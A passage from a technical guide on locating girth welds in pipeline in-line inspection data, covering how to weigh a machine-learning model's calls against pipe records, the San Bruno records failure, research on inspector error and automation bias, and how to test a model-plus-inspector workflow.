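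Short pieces are especially likely to remain unmatched. Cenosco set the tolerance at 5% because a 5 mm error is 1% of the length of a half-metre piece. Even so, 5% of that length is 2.5 cm, not much more than the distance between two records from the Colombian tool. Repairs often leave short pieces, and the pipe tally is most likely to be out of date where repairs were made. Unmatched welds are therefore worth checking, but the lack of a match is poor evidence that a call is false.

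The program also plots the difference in position between matched welds along the line. A smooth curve suggests a good match, while a sudden jump suggests a bad one or a large repair. In one of Cenosco's examples, work between two inspections had shortened a 193-metre stretch by 16 metres, and the automatic matching failed. Cenosco asks the user to check this plot and sign it off before comparing defects, and lets the user supply a manual list of matches. Neither Cenosco nor Madden and Council report how often weld matches are wrong.

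### Earlier inspections, repairs and fittings

Crews can add welds between inspections, but a weld disappears only if a crew removes the pipe around it. If an earlier run shows a weld that the new run does not, and the surrounding pipes are unchanged, one of the two inspections is wrong. If only the new run shows the weld, a repair may have added it, and the inspector should ask the operator about work done between the two dates. Madden and Council found that matching pipes between runs also helps to identify replaced sections.

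The inspector should compare the earlier trace, not just the earlier weld list, because the list may contain an old mistake. *Algorithm and Application of Pipeline In-Line Inspection Data Alignment*, a conference abstract, reports mismatched, missing and misreported features as inspections became widespread in China.

Several other things can look like a girth weld. The descriptions below are typical patterns, and a particular tool may show them differently.

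| Feature | Signal around the pipe | Signal along the pipe | Effect on weld spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girth weld | All the way round | One short disturbance, often with a jolt | Divides the gap into plausible pipe lengths |
| Replaced section | All the way round | Usually two welds close together | Adds one or more short pieces |
| Repair sleeve fitted outside the pipe | Usually all the way round | Two edges with extra metal between them, often with little jolt | None |
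| Branch or illegal tap | Mainly on one side | Short | None |

An illegal tap will not be in the operator's records, so the lack of an entry does not rule one out. The inspector should report a suspected tap to the operator immediately.

### Combining the model's call with the records

Bayes' rule shows how far the model's call should change an opinion based on the records. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that there is a weld divided by the chance that there isn't:

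new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a call is the rate at which the model makes that call at welds divided by the rate at which it makes it elsewhere. The Colombian model has a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.0%, so the ratio is 0.997/0.010, or about 100, for a "weld" call and 0.003/0.990, or about 1/330, for a "no weld" call.

Suppose the tally lists a weld at the point and the operator knows of no repairs, so the records make a weld 95% likely, or odds of 19 to 1. A "no weld" call reduces those odds to 19/330, a probability of about 5%. Now suppose the tally and an earlier inspection both show unbroken pipe, so the records put the chance of a weld at 1 in 500. A "weld" call raises the odds from 1/499 to about 1/5, a probability of about 17%.

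| Starting probability from the records (invented) | After a "weld" call | After a "no weld" call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 17% | Below 0.001% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.3% |
| 95% | Above 99.9% | 5% |

The 5% and 17% results both fall within the 1% to 90% referral band from the earlier cost example. They are too high to dismiss and too low to accept, so they would stay with the inspector.

The starting figures here are guesses, but a contractor could estimate them by counting how often the tally had been right on lines with well-verified welds. The model's figures are uncertain too. Three errors in 300 are compatible with a false-call rate of 0.2% to 2.9%, so the 17% could be anywhere from about 6% to 50%. The 5% could similarly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 26%.

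A more serious problem with using these averages for a referred point is that most of the test points were probably easy, whereas the software refers a point because it is hard. A "no weld" label with a 30% chance of a weld is much weaker evidence than an average "no weld" label, so the inspector should use the score instead. If the developer calibrated it on equal numbers of weld and non-weld points, a score of p has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p), which is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, in the example. This lowers a starting probability of 95% to 89%, and one of 1 in 500 to less than 0.1%. When the score is doubtful, the answer therefore depends mostly on the records.

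The score must not already include a correction for the base rate, because the record-based probability replaces the base rate. Applying both would count the rarity of welds twice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others, given whether there is a weld. Suppose the contractor runs the same model on an earlier recording of the point that reached 17% after a "weld" call, and gets "weld" again. Multiplying by 100 a second time gives 95%. But if the model misclassified a repair sleeve once, it would probably do so again. The second call might show that the signal is real and permanent, but it adds little evidence that the signal is a weld.

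The pipe tally creates a less obvious overlap. Arizmendi and colleagues took their training labels from the owner's tally, so the model learned to reproduce the tally, including any errors. Suppose a repair crew left unusual-looking welds that nobody listed, and some of those points entered the training data as "no weld". The model may then reject similar welds elsewhere. An inspector who sees "no weld" in both the tally and the model's output may count them as two separate reasons to believe it, even though both come from the same omission.

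In the Colombian study, this effect was probably small, because a random sample of 919 non-weld training points from more than two million records would rarely include an unlisted weld. The danger increases if a developer retrains the model on its apparent false calls. Some of them will be real welds missing from the tally, and retraining will teach the model to classify them as non-welds.

Alignment errors can do more damage because a single error can put many labels on the wrong records. This can happen if the developer's match between the tally and the recording is off by one pipe after a repair, or if the developer fails to correct for drift. Arizmendi and colleagues do not describe how they aligned the tally with the recording.

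Tally errors also make the test scores of 99.7% and 99.0% less reliable. The best protection is to train the model on other pipelines and to check doubtful points against evidence not used in training, such as seam positions, repair invoices or excavation photographs.

### San Bruno: records that described a different pipe

A Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured under San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, showed how wrong a pipeline's records can be.

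PG&E's drawings listed seamless steel pipe, 30 inches (76 cm) in diameter, but NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), an urgent letter issued that January, reported that the pipe had lengthwise welded seams. Some pieces were only about 1.2 metres long, and investigators could not confirm who had made each of them. NTSB's final report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), traced the fracture to a partly welded seam in one of six of these short pieces. The defect would have been visible when PG&E installed the pipe in 1956.

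The girth welds were unusual too. The 8.4-metre section that the explosion threw from the ground consisted of four short pieces and one longer pipe (California Public Utilities Commission, CPUC), so it had four girth welds where there would normally be one at most. According to a filing in the Commission's case, CPUC (2013), no construction drawing showed this arrangement in reasonable detail. The filing is one side's argument, not a ruling, but it is consistent with what investigators found.

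The error survived for decades. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a September letter to the federal pipeline regulator, reported that PG&E's database still listed the pipe as seamless at the time of the accident. State auditors had only spot-checked the database, and federal rules set no deadline for filling in missing data. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PG&E, sent the same day, added that the company did not require its database to be complete and accurate.

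The NTSB blamed the rupture on poor quality control in 1956 and a later safety programme that failed to find the defective pipe. The wrong records weakened that programme but did not cause the rupture by themselves. There was no in-line recording for an analyst to misjudge, because the shape of this section prevented in-line tools from passing through. An in-line inspection would probably have shown the closely spaced girth welds, but an inspector who trusted the drawings might have taken some of them for false calls.

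### The US standard for records

In its January 2011 letter, the NTSB urged PG&E to find records that were "traceable, verifiable, and complete". The federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), defined these terms in a Federal Register advisory bulletin (2012). The standard covers records that support a pipeline's maximum allowable operating pressure and does not set rules for weld lists, but it is still a good way to decide how far to trust a tally entry.

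| Term | PHMSA's definition | A possible test for a pipe tally entry |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Clearly linked to original information about the pipe | Does it come from the construction crew's or repair crew's own measurements? |
| Verifiable | Confirmed by separate, complementary documents | Does an excavation report or repair invoice agree with it? |
| Complete | Finalised, with a signature, date or other suitable marking | Is it dated, signed and linked to a particular pipe? |

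PHMSA warns in a bulletin that records copied from original documents may contain errors and often need checking against other documents. Many pipe tallies are such copies. If an operator cannot find adequate records, PHMSA suggests examining or testing the pipe, and it recommends a more conservative approach where information is unknown.

The standard later became binding. PHMSA's 2019 rule required operators of certain gas transmission pipelines to reconfirm the maximum pressure if they lacked such records. PHMSA later amended the rule to limit this condition to pipelines without an adequate pressure test record. Operators must complete the work on at least half of the affected mileage by July 2028, according to PHMSA's *Batch 1 FAQs* (2020). A correction by PHMSA (2025) relaxed the standard for tests before 19 August 1970, whose records no longer need every item listed in the current rules.

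Federal rules also help the inspector indirectly. Operators of steel transmission pipelines must keep the manufacturing records they have, including wall thickness and seam type, for the life of the pipeline, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *2024 Construction Records Presentation* (2024). Both characteristics help identify a pipe in a recording.

Newer pipelines should have better tallies. Trimble's *Automatic distance between pipeline point calculations* describes survey software that measures the distance between welds during construction and warns the crew if that distance doesn't match the pipe length in the tally. This catches mistakes while the crew can still see the pipe, but not unreported repairs made years later.

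### What experience adds, and when it misleads

An experienced inspector knows things that are in neither the tally nor the model. They may remember that one operator's repair crews rarely update the records, that a particular tool gives odd readings after a tight bend, or that builders often used short pieces near road crossings. This knowledge suggests where to look and which record to ask for.

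Former employees may remember useful details, and the NTSB noted in a January 2011 letter that they might also hold relevant records. Its investigation of the 2007 Minneapolis bridge collapse found that a retired engineer had personally kept critical design documents from the 1960s. Tracking down retired staff would be excessive for one doubtful weld, but reasonable if a whole section of a tally looks wrong.

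Experience can mislead an inspector who accepts a familiar explanation too quickly. In April 2000, the Piney Point oil pipeline broke at the Chalk Point power station in Maryland, at a buckle that an earlier in-line inspection had recorded. The NTSB found that the data had been misread as a T-piece, a branch fitting. An inspector who explains a strange signal as a fitting should therefore find that fitting in the records, or at least explain why it might be missing from them.

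Cuervo and McQueen, who discuss the same accident, report that more than 30% of the pipelines involved in US spills from 2010 to 2020 had in-line data from the point of failure. This shows that collecting the data is often not enough to prevent a spill, but the figure is not a rate of analyst error, since some of the damage may have developed after the inspection or been of a kind the tool could not detect.

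The usual 12-metre spacing can mislead in the same way. An inspector who expects a weld at a certain point may see one in ordinary noise, so it helps to read the signals first and to look at a few places nearby where no weld should be. If the trace looks much the same there, the signal adds little evidence beyond the spacing.

### Deciding, leaving open or excavating

In the invented example, the doubtful point lies within 10 cm of a listed weld and splits a 24.2-metre gap almost in half. The inspector should override the model and accept the point as a weld unless the seam runs straight through.

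The point with a 17% chance of being a weld is harder. With the earlier invented costs of 500 for a false call and 5,000 for a missed weld, accepting "weld" costs a little over 400 on average, and accepting "no weld" about twice as much, so even perfect information would be worth only a little over 400. That could justify phoning the operator's maintenance department, but an excavation would be hard to justify.

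An error matters more when there is severe corrosion nearby, because it could send the crew to the wrong pipe. The crew may be able to check the doubtful weld at little extra cost by extending a trench that the operator already plans to dig. If not, the inspection sheet can give the corrosion's distance from the nearest undisputed weld and mention the doubtful one, so that the crew knows which two pipe lengths to expect.

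An inspector may leave a point open, provided the pipe tally marks it as unconfirmed. One who has to choose "weld" or "no weld" will produce a list that looks more certain than it is, and the next developer may use that list as training data.

### Writing down an override

An override should leave enough information for someone else to repeat the decision. Cenosco's program shows how easily this can be lost: to add a match manually, the user enters the weld's distance in each run and saves it, with no step for giving a reason. The record for the invented example could look like this:

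| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | 18,398.0 m on the odometer, 12.0 m after the previous clear weld |
| Inspector's first reading | Faint weld, about 60% confident, before seeing the label |
| Model's result | "No weld", 30% chance of a weld, with the model version |
| Pipe tally | Weld listed at 18,248.0 m, 0.1 m from the corrected position, with the tally's date and origin |
| Spacing | 24.2 m without the weld, 12.0 and 12.2 m with it |
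| Earlier inspection | Weld visible in the trace, not just in the list |
| Decision | Weld accepted, model overridden |
| Reason | Position and spacing agree, and the seam changes position here |
| What would reverse it | A record of a sleeve at this point, or an excavation that finds no weld |

The entry also needs a date and the name of the person responsible. The contractor should keep the model's original label alongside the inspector's decision. Otherwise, if an excavation later exposes the pipe, nobody will be able to tell whether the model or the inspector was right.

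## How well inspectors judge, alone and with a machine's answer in view

Referring a doubtful case to an inspector helps only if the inspector is more likely than the model to judge it correctly. Qualified inspectors make more mistakes than might be expected from their certificates, and they judge differently after seeing a computer's answer. Most of the evidence again comes from flaw detection, so its error rates do not transfer directly to girth welds.

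### How much inspectors differ when they work alone

In a round robin, several inspectors examine the same parts, and the organisers compare their reports with the known flaws. Britain's Health and Safety Executive launched one, called PANI, in 1997. Twenty operators examined welded specimens by hand with ultrasound (Bainbridge and McGrath, 2001, in *Non-Destructive Testing*). All held the same level of ultrasonic qualification and averaged 15 years in testing. Sixteen of them covered nearly all the specimens. The best three each found 14 of the 20 flaws (70%), and the worst found 6 (30%). Overall, the sixteen found 56% of the flaws they had a chance to find.

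How reliably operators found flaws depended heavily on the part. On a simple weld in a vessel wall, the 20 operators missed one flaw in 60 attempts. On harder shapes, which produce echoes of their own, three flaws were each found by only one operator. A clear girth weld is closer to the easy cases, but the welds that software refers to inspectors are the hard ones.

Other round robins had similar results. Detection rates ranged from 67% to 96% in the European PISC III programme, which used larger cracks in thick plate, and were about 50% in a Dutch study. The NRC also found large differences between teams when it tested inspections of nuclear welds and nozzles, and concluded that a team's skill was very important.

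Some of this variation does not apply to in-line inspection. McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic (2016), in *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge*, report that the PISC III operators' detection rates changed from day to day, and even between morning and afternoon. The operators often left gaps between scan lines or lost good contact between the probe and the steel. An in-line tool does the scanning, so an analyst cannot make those mistakes but can still lose concentration. At the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in the United States, two analysts missed a sign of a flaw in an automated ultrasonic inspection. One had worked 24 days without a day off and the other 17, in cramped and noisy quarters that they considered normal.

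Radiograph readers are a closer comparison, because they also interpret a finished recording. The trade journal Quality Magazine describes a test with 96 radiographs. Readers disagreed on 17% of them if they had gone through the same training programme, and on 44% if they had learned from a master. If these figures describe pairs of readers who choose between two answers and make independent mistakes, the disagreement rates correspond to error rates of about 9% and 33%.

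None of these exercises tested in-line inspection analysts. The closest figure for weld location comes from INGU, whose labellers disagreed on 0.1% to 2% of welds, or 3 to 60 on a line with 3,000. The disagreements probably concern the faint welds, so the rate could be much higher among the welds that software refers to analysts. For example, if software referred 150 of the 3,000 welds and all 60 disagreements fell among them, the rate for referred welds would be 40%.

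### Experience, training and selection

Pipeline operators often feel they can trust only one particular inspector, according to Battelle's *Human Centric Approach to Improve Pipeline Non-Destructive Evaluation (NDE) Performance and Reliability* (2016). Battelle, a US research organisation, interviewed 24 field inspectors whose employers considered them especially accomplished. The inspectors rated deciding whether data were acceptable among the most important and difficult parts of the job, and named workload, time pressure and poor communication as the main obstacles. Battelle collected opinions and did not test how many flaws the inspectors found.

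Years of experience are a poor predictor of an inspector's accuracy. In the PANI exercise, three operators' results for a scrapped boiler closely matched what the organisers found when they cut it open. One had inspected many boilers of that type, but the other two had not, and neither age nor qualifications distinguished the three. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, found the research on experience contradictory, with one study linking longer experience to fewer ultrasonic errors and several others finding no link. EPRI notes that US nuclear inspectors have often needed several attempts to pass practical ultrasonic tests.

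Training for the specific job has better support. McGrath and colleagues report that in a later phase of PANI, training and improved procedures more than doubled the detection rate for some complex flaws and shapes, with smaller gains on simple ones. This suggests that a pipeline contractor would do better to train analysts on difficult points from verified lines, such as welds beside sleeves and bends, than to give them a general course, which would mostly cover welds that the software already finds.

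### Rare targets and long sessions

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they stop searching sooner when they hardly ever find anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

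Tyystjärvi, Virkkunen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated defect detection in digital radiography of aerospace welds using deep learning*, describe the same danger in weld inspection, where critical flaws are rare and the images monotonous. Girth welds are not rare overall and should be fairly common among referred points, but they are extremely rare among the stretches that a good model has labelled "no weld". On the earlier estimate for the Colombian line, about 32,700 stretches would carry that label and nine of them, or about one in 3,600, would contain a weld. An inspector who checked a random sample of these stretches might never see a weld, and could easily overlook one if it appeared. This is another reason to mix the sample with referred points.

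Long sessions make the problem worse. McGrath and colleagues cite research in which the eyes of people reading mammograms tired after about 30 minutes, sometimes without the readers noticing. A contractor can deal with this cheaply by scheduling breaks and not leaving all the doubtful points for the end of the day.

### Are models better than inspectors?

*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2021) directly compared a neural network with human inspectors on ultrasonic recordings of a pipe weld and found that the network matched them. Researchers in Finland have described some flaw-detection models as superhuman, a stronger claim than this comparison supports. Models have improved since then, so a current one could probably do better with the same data.

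A model should do well on such a task because it never gets tired and can use more of the signal than a person can see. Tyystjärvi and colleagues explain that a typical digital radiograph has 4,096 or 16,384 shades of grey. An ordinary monitor displays 256 and the eye can distinguish about 900, so inspectors keep adjusting brightness and contrast to examine one part of the range at a time. Software can process all the shades at once. Analysts who view magnetic readings as colours on a screen probably face a similar limit.

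However, the tests were much simpler than field work. Virkkunen and colleagues had three real cracks in one stainless steel weld, and produced the rest of their examples by altering the cracks' signals and inserting them elsewhere in the recording. These "virtual flaws" are a sensible way to make up for scarce training data, and inspectors also train on them. But a model that has learned variations on three cracks may do badly on a different kind of crack or a different weld. Tyystjärvi and colleagues tested their network under more realistic conditions, as an inspector's aid on production radiographs. They found that it was easy to use, detected flaws with high reliability, and had an acceptable rate of false calls.

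More recent results vary with the data. The best model Tunukovic and colleagues tested in 2025 found every plastic insert, while the best detector Qu and colleagues tried in 2026 found only about half of the objects in their pipeline images. Neither team tested inspectors on the same data, so these results do not show whether people would have done better.

A comparison also has to count both misses and false calls. Enkvist, Edland and Svenson (1999) point out in *Human Factors Aspects of Non-Destructive Testing in the Nuclear Power Context* that inspectors, like models, can miss fewer flaws by making more false calls. If a model finds 95% of the flaws and an inspector finds 85%, the model may just be reporting flaws more readily, so a fair test compares them at the same rate of false calls.

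For weld location, the inspectors should also have the pipe tally and earlier inspections, as they would at work. A test that showed them only a single window of signal would leave out the information that makes them worth consulting.

### Bertović's test of a faulty software report

An inspector who sees the model's label can accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. These errors are called misuse and disuse of an automated aid. Bertović measured both in the evaluation of eddy current data from welds in copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel.

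Seventy people training in non-destructive testing each received seven images of welds, with 36 flaw signals in total, and a report that supposedly came from detection software. Bertović had prepared the reports herself and planted seven errors in them. After about half an hour of instruction, the trainees had to follow a short written procedure to check that the report listed every signal and gave its size correctly. She told half of them that the software was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was not always correct. She excluded two participants who had changed nearly every size, which left 68.

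| Planted error | Number | Accepted on average | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed flaw | 3 | 1.75 | 58% |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 49% |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 | 54% |
| All | 7 | 3.79 | 54% |

Every participant accepted at least one error. Screen recordings of 44 participants help explain why. The procedure required participants to zoom in on every signal and measure it, but only 57% zoomed in on all the signals and only 39% measured them all. Those who accepted two or three of the missed flaws zoomed in and measured less than the others.

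The participants also introduced errors into correct entries. Forty-eight of the 68 changed at least one size that was correct in the report, and 10 made a detection mistake on a correctly reported flaw. Overall, their checking raised the detection rate from 91% to 94% (from three missed flaws to about two) but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86% (from two wrong sizes to almost five).

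The sizing result is probably the less relevant one for pipelines. Bertović suspects that some participants misunderstood which pixels to include or entered a value in the wrong spreadsheet cell, and locating a weld does not require that kind of measurement.

Describing the software as reliable made no measurable difference. The two groups rated its performance about equally after using it, so the description had apparently not changed their beliefs about it. The errors also came early, with the first appearing among each participant's first ten signals. Bertović found that participants who noticed an error early accepted an average of 2.86 of the seven errors, compared with 4.12 for those who noticed one later. She thinks this suggests that an early failure makes people more careful. It could equally mean that careful people catch errors sooner, since anyone who accepts most of the errors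 will usually be late in noticing the first.

Participants who described themselves as less willing to take risks accepted an average of 2.41 of the four false alarms and wrong sizes, compared with 1.66 among the more willing. Attitude to risk made no difference to how many missed flaws they accepted. Disagreeing with a computer may feel risky even when it is the safer choice.

The experiment has several limits. No group did the task without the report, so some of the "accepted" misses may be flaws that the trainees would have overlooked anyway. The trainees worked anonymously on simplified software, with nothing at stake if they were wrong. The report also had errors in 18% of its entries, far more than a good weld finder should make. In several experiments that Bertović cites, people checked more reliable automation less thoroughly, so misuse could be more common with a better model.

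### When a review adds more errors than it removes

The earlier cost formulas gave the inspector a single error rate. If the inspector can see the label, it is better to use two: u, the share of wrong labels the inspector accepts, and d, the share of right labels the inspector changes. If a share w of N labels is wrong, then

errors after review = N[w·u + (1 − w)·d]

Review reduces the number of errors only if w is greater than d / (1 − u + d).

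Bertović's trainees accepted 54% of the false alarms and rejected about 1% of the correctly reported flaws. At those rates, review removes more errors than it adds only if more than about 2% of the labels are wrong. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 points that a model has labelled "weld".

| False welds before review | False welds left | Real welds deleted | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
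| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 54 | 9 | 63 |
| 400 | 216 | 6 | 222 |

On the Colombian line, the model's 3,321 weld calls would include about 330 false ones. A reviewer with these rates would remove 152 of the false calls but also 30 real welds, although the model had missed only nine. With the earlier invented costs of 500 for a false call and 5,000 for a missed weld, the review would save 76,000 on false calls and add 150,000 for missed welds, not counting the reviewer's pay.

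An experienced analyst would presumably delete far fewer real welds than a trainee with half an hour's instruction. The 1% figure is also uncertain, and Bertović did not treat the loss as statistically significant. But an inspector who checks thousands of correct labels must be extremely accurate to avoid doing harm. This strongly favors referring only the doubtful points, where many of the labels are wrong, and treating the sample of confident labels as a measurement. If the inspector disagrees with a label in that sample, a second person should check it before anyone changes the tally.

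### Checking a colleague's work

Bertović also ran two experiments on pairs of human inspectors. She expected people to put in less effort when they shared responsibility, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

The first experiment studied the person who inspects first. Each of 29 participants, mostly trainees, searched 20 ultrasonic images containing 37 flaw signals. They did this twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the work. Their results did not differ measurably. Both times they missed about one signal and misjudged five or six sizes. This is mildly reassuring, but the same people did both versions of a short task and may have approached them in the same way.

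In the second experiment, 55 participants checked a report that supposedly came from another inspector. Bertović told some of them that this inspector had long experience. She expected this group to trust the report more, but they accepted no more errors than the others. Both groups reduced the number of missed flaws and false alarms in the report, but the number of wrong sizes stayed the same.

The report probably contained too many errors to test the idea. Bertović meant to plant nine, but a later check found 13, so roughly a third of the content was wrong. Participants could see that their supposedly experienced partner was unreliable, and rated their own work higher. The result is weak evidence of how people would check a good analyst or model, whose occasional mistakes come after hundreds of correct answers. In an earlier experiment by Conte and Jacobs, students who checked transcripts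 made more errors when they believed they were working with a reliable partner or computer.

Inspectors may underestimate the value of a second inspection. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% thought they were unlikely to find something another inspector had missed. Yet in the PANI exercise, each of the three best operators must have found at least eight flaws that the worst one missed. Bainbridge and McGrath recommend considering several independent inspections for complicated parts, and Bertović adds that the second inspector should not know the first one's findings. The steam generator rules apply the same principle to the primary and secondary analysts.

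### Results from medicine and other fields

Experienced professionals also follow faulty aids. In a mammography study that Bertović describes, film readers examined 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The software marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 11 and missed 9. Readers who used the software detected fewer of the 20 cancers it had mismarked or missed than readers who worked without it. They apparently took unmarked areas to be safer than they would have on a plain film, and an analyst could do the same with a stretch of pipe that has no weld marker.

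Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as an inspector does. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. For weld location, this favours using inspectors where they have information the model lacks, such as repair records.

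A large Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI, tested something close to referral. Software scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened this way, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers for everyone, and that the reading workload was 44% lower. This is the best evidence that dividing cases by score can save work without losing accuracy. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial does not support accepting confident labels without review.

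### Judging before seeing the label

The simplest remedy for misuse is to have the inspector record a judgement first. The evidence suggests that this reduces misuse but increases disuse. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a judgement before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

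People tend to defend an answer once they have given it. This is another reason to record the first reading as a level of confidence, which is easier to revise than a plain "weld" or "no weld". The software could also send a point to a second inspector when the first reading conflicts with the model's label and the records do not show which is right. This adds little work if only a few hundred points need review.

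### Planted test cases and feedback

In the research Bertović reviewed, people checked automation more thoroughly after experiencing its failures during training, and warning them that it could fail was not enough. A contractor could therefore start inspectors on a set of verified points, some with wrong labels, and afterwards show them which wrong labels they missed. The set should also include correct labels on odd-looking welds, or inspectors may just learn to distrust the model.

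The contractor could also plant verified points in the daily work. It could then measure misuse and disuse separately, and keep real welds from becoming too rare in the sample of "no weld" stretches. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses that followed. The planted points need a hidden marker so that the software can remove them before anyone compiles the pipe tally.

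A few planted points give only a rough measurement. If an inspector accepts 5 of 20 wrong labels, the measured rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 49%. A sample this small is enough to identify a serious problem but not to rank two good inspectors.

Feedback from excavations is more convincing than feedback from planted points, but it arrives months later and covers few welds. Enkvist and colleagues consider feedback important to inspection quality but note that researchers still need to establish exactly how it affects performance. The pipeline inspectors Battelle interviewed also valued feedback, and Battelle proposed a forum where they could share lessons from past jobs. Analysts would benefit from a similar forum, particularly if it included photographs of the exposed pipe beside the original signal.

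### Showing why the model chose a label

Many developers hope that explanations will help inspectors decide when to trust a model. In *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet and Defect Detection*, Basha and Nambiar (2025) asked certified inspectors to assess two kinds of explanation for a model that sorted X-ray images of welds into cracks, porosity, lack of penetration and no defect. Grad-CAM produced a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the label. LIME altered parts of the image, measured how the model's output changed, and outlined the parts that mattered.

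The inspectors recorded whether each display revealed the defect and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They preferred Grad-CAM, which was also more robust on noisy and underexposed images. Basha and Nambiar then compared its heatmaps with defects that experts had outlined on 1,031 images. On average, the heatmaps covered 77% of the outlined area. This measure does not penalise a heatmap for highlighting sound metal, so one that lit up the whole image would score 100%.

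Basha and Nambiar did not test whether the displays improved anyone's decisions. Inspectors may find a heatmap convincing and still accept a wrong label, perhaps more readily than without it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. A useful test would give inspectors the same kinds of points with and without the display, include some wrong labels, and count separately how often inspectors accept wrong labels and how often they reject correct ones.

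For weld location, the display could instead show the raw trace, the distances to the neighbouring welds and the nearest entry in the pipe tally, all of which the inspector can check without relying on the model. It could also list known weaknesses, such as a tendency to mistake sleeves for welds. Bertović suggests that people use an aid more sensibly if they know why it might fail, and an inspector who has been warned about sleeves knows which repair record to look for.

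## Testing the arrangement and watching it in service

The contractor has to test the model, the referral rule and the inspector together, on a pipeline whose data was not used in training. Measuring the model's and the inspector's error rates separately does not show how many mistakes will end up in the pipe tally, because the referral rule sends the inspector the hardest points, and the inspector may judge them differently when the model's label is visible.

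### Setting up the test

Before the test, the contractor should freeze the model, the calibration curve, the referral limits and the inspector's written procedure. Otherwise the developer can adjust any of them after seeing the results, and the score will overstate how well the arrangement works.

The software should process a complete recording, with a weld about every 12 metres and valves, bends and sleeves wherever they occur. A selected set of welds and plain pipe would leave out many of the features that cause false calls. It would also give inspectors an unrealistic mix, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

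Several inspectors should take part, since their accuracy varies so much. They should have the same pipe tally and repair records as they would at work, mistakes included, but not the verified list of welds. Half can use the model on the first part of the line and work alone on the second, while the others do the reverse. This also tests whether the arrangement does better than an inspector without software. Each inspector sees each part only once, so nobody can answer from memory.

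The tally cannot serve as the reference for testing a model. If it is wrong about 0.5% of the welds, it cannot show whether a model misses 0.3% of them. Excavation gives much better evidence, but ordinary digs are a biased sample. Crews measure from listed girth welds, so the weld in the trench is usually one that the software or an analyst had already found. Crews find a missed weld only when they expose pipe that the list shows as unbroken. The contractor should record the full length of pipe in every trench, including the parts without a weld.

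It is more practical to test on a recently built line whose construction crew surveyed every weld, and to inspect that line again with a different kind of tool, than to dig up a whole pipeline. The contractor can then excavate where the survey, the second tool and the arrangement disagree, and use trenches planned for other reasons to check some of the places where they agree.

Inspection vendors already calibrate their tools in pull-through tests, according to UKOPA. These tests help establish how a tool responds to known features, but a short test pipe has too few welds and too little variety to test a weld finder.

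### Counting errors among points that nobody reviewed

The next table gives invented results for 12 km of pipe, divided into 12,000 one-metre stretches.

| Outcome | Stretches with a weld | Stretches without a weld |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts "weld" | 930 | 15 |
| Software accepts "no weld" | 6 | 10,785 |
| Referred, inspector decides "weld" | 58 | 20 |
| Referred, inspector decides "no weld" | 4 | 170 |
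| Referred, inspector leaves open | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The arrangement missed 10 of the 1,000 welds and left two more open. Six of the ten never reached an inspector, so even a perfect inspector could not have caught them. A contractor could recover those six only by referring more points. If the contractor checked only the 264 referred points, they would find just the other four missed welds and wrongly conclude that the inspector was the main weakness.

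Open points need their own row, because counting them as errors would encourage inspectors to guess, and counting them as correct would reward an inspector who never decided anything. An "unknown" is also useful to the operator. Cuervo and McQueen point out that the operator at Piney Point might have excavated if the report had called the misread buckle an unknown.

The contractor must also decide in advance how close a reported weld has to be to the real one to count as found. A weld reported 3 metres from its true position would mislead a crew almost as much as a missed one. With a tolerance of half a metre, that report would count as one missed weld and one false call.

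### The evidence ENIQ asks for

ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13, the 2021 guidance that describes the four cases of use, lists the evidence a developer should supply. ENIQ says the principles also apply outside nuclear plants, and the right-hand column below adapts them to weld location.

| ENIQ's recommendation for flaw detection | Possible equivalent for weld location |
|---|---|
| Describe the data well enough for others to judge whether they are sufficient, representative and free of harmful bias | List the pipelines, tools and pipe sizes, count the bends, valves and sleeves, and explain how the developer chose the non-weld points |
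| Keep training, test and qualification data separate, with the last under an independent body's control | Keep all the data from one pipeline in the same set, and have someone outside the development team hold the final set |
| Freeze the model and record its version | Give the model, calibration curve and referral limits a single version number |
| Choose performance measures that suit the task, justify them and estimate their uncertainty | Report missed welds and false calls with confidence intervals, at the frequency of welds found in service |
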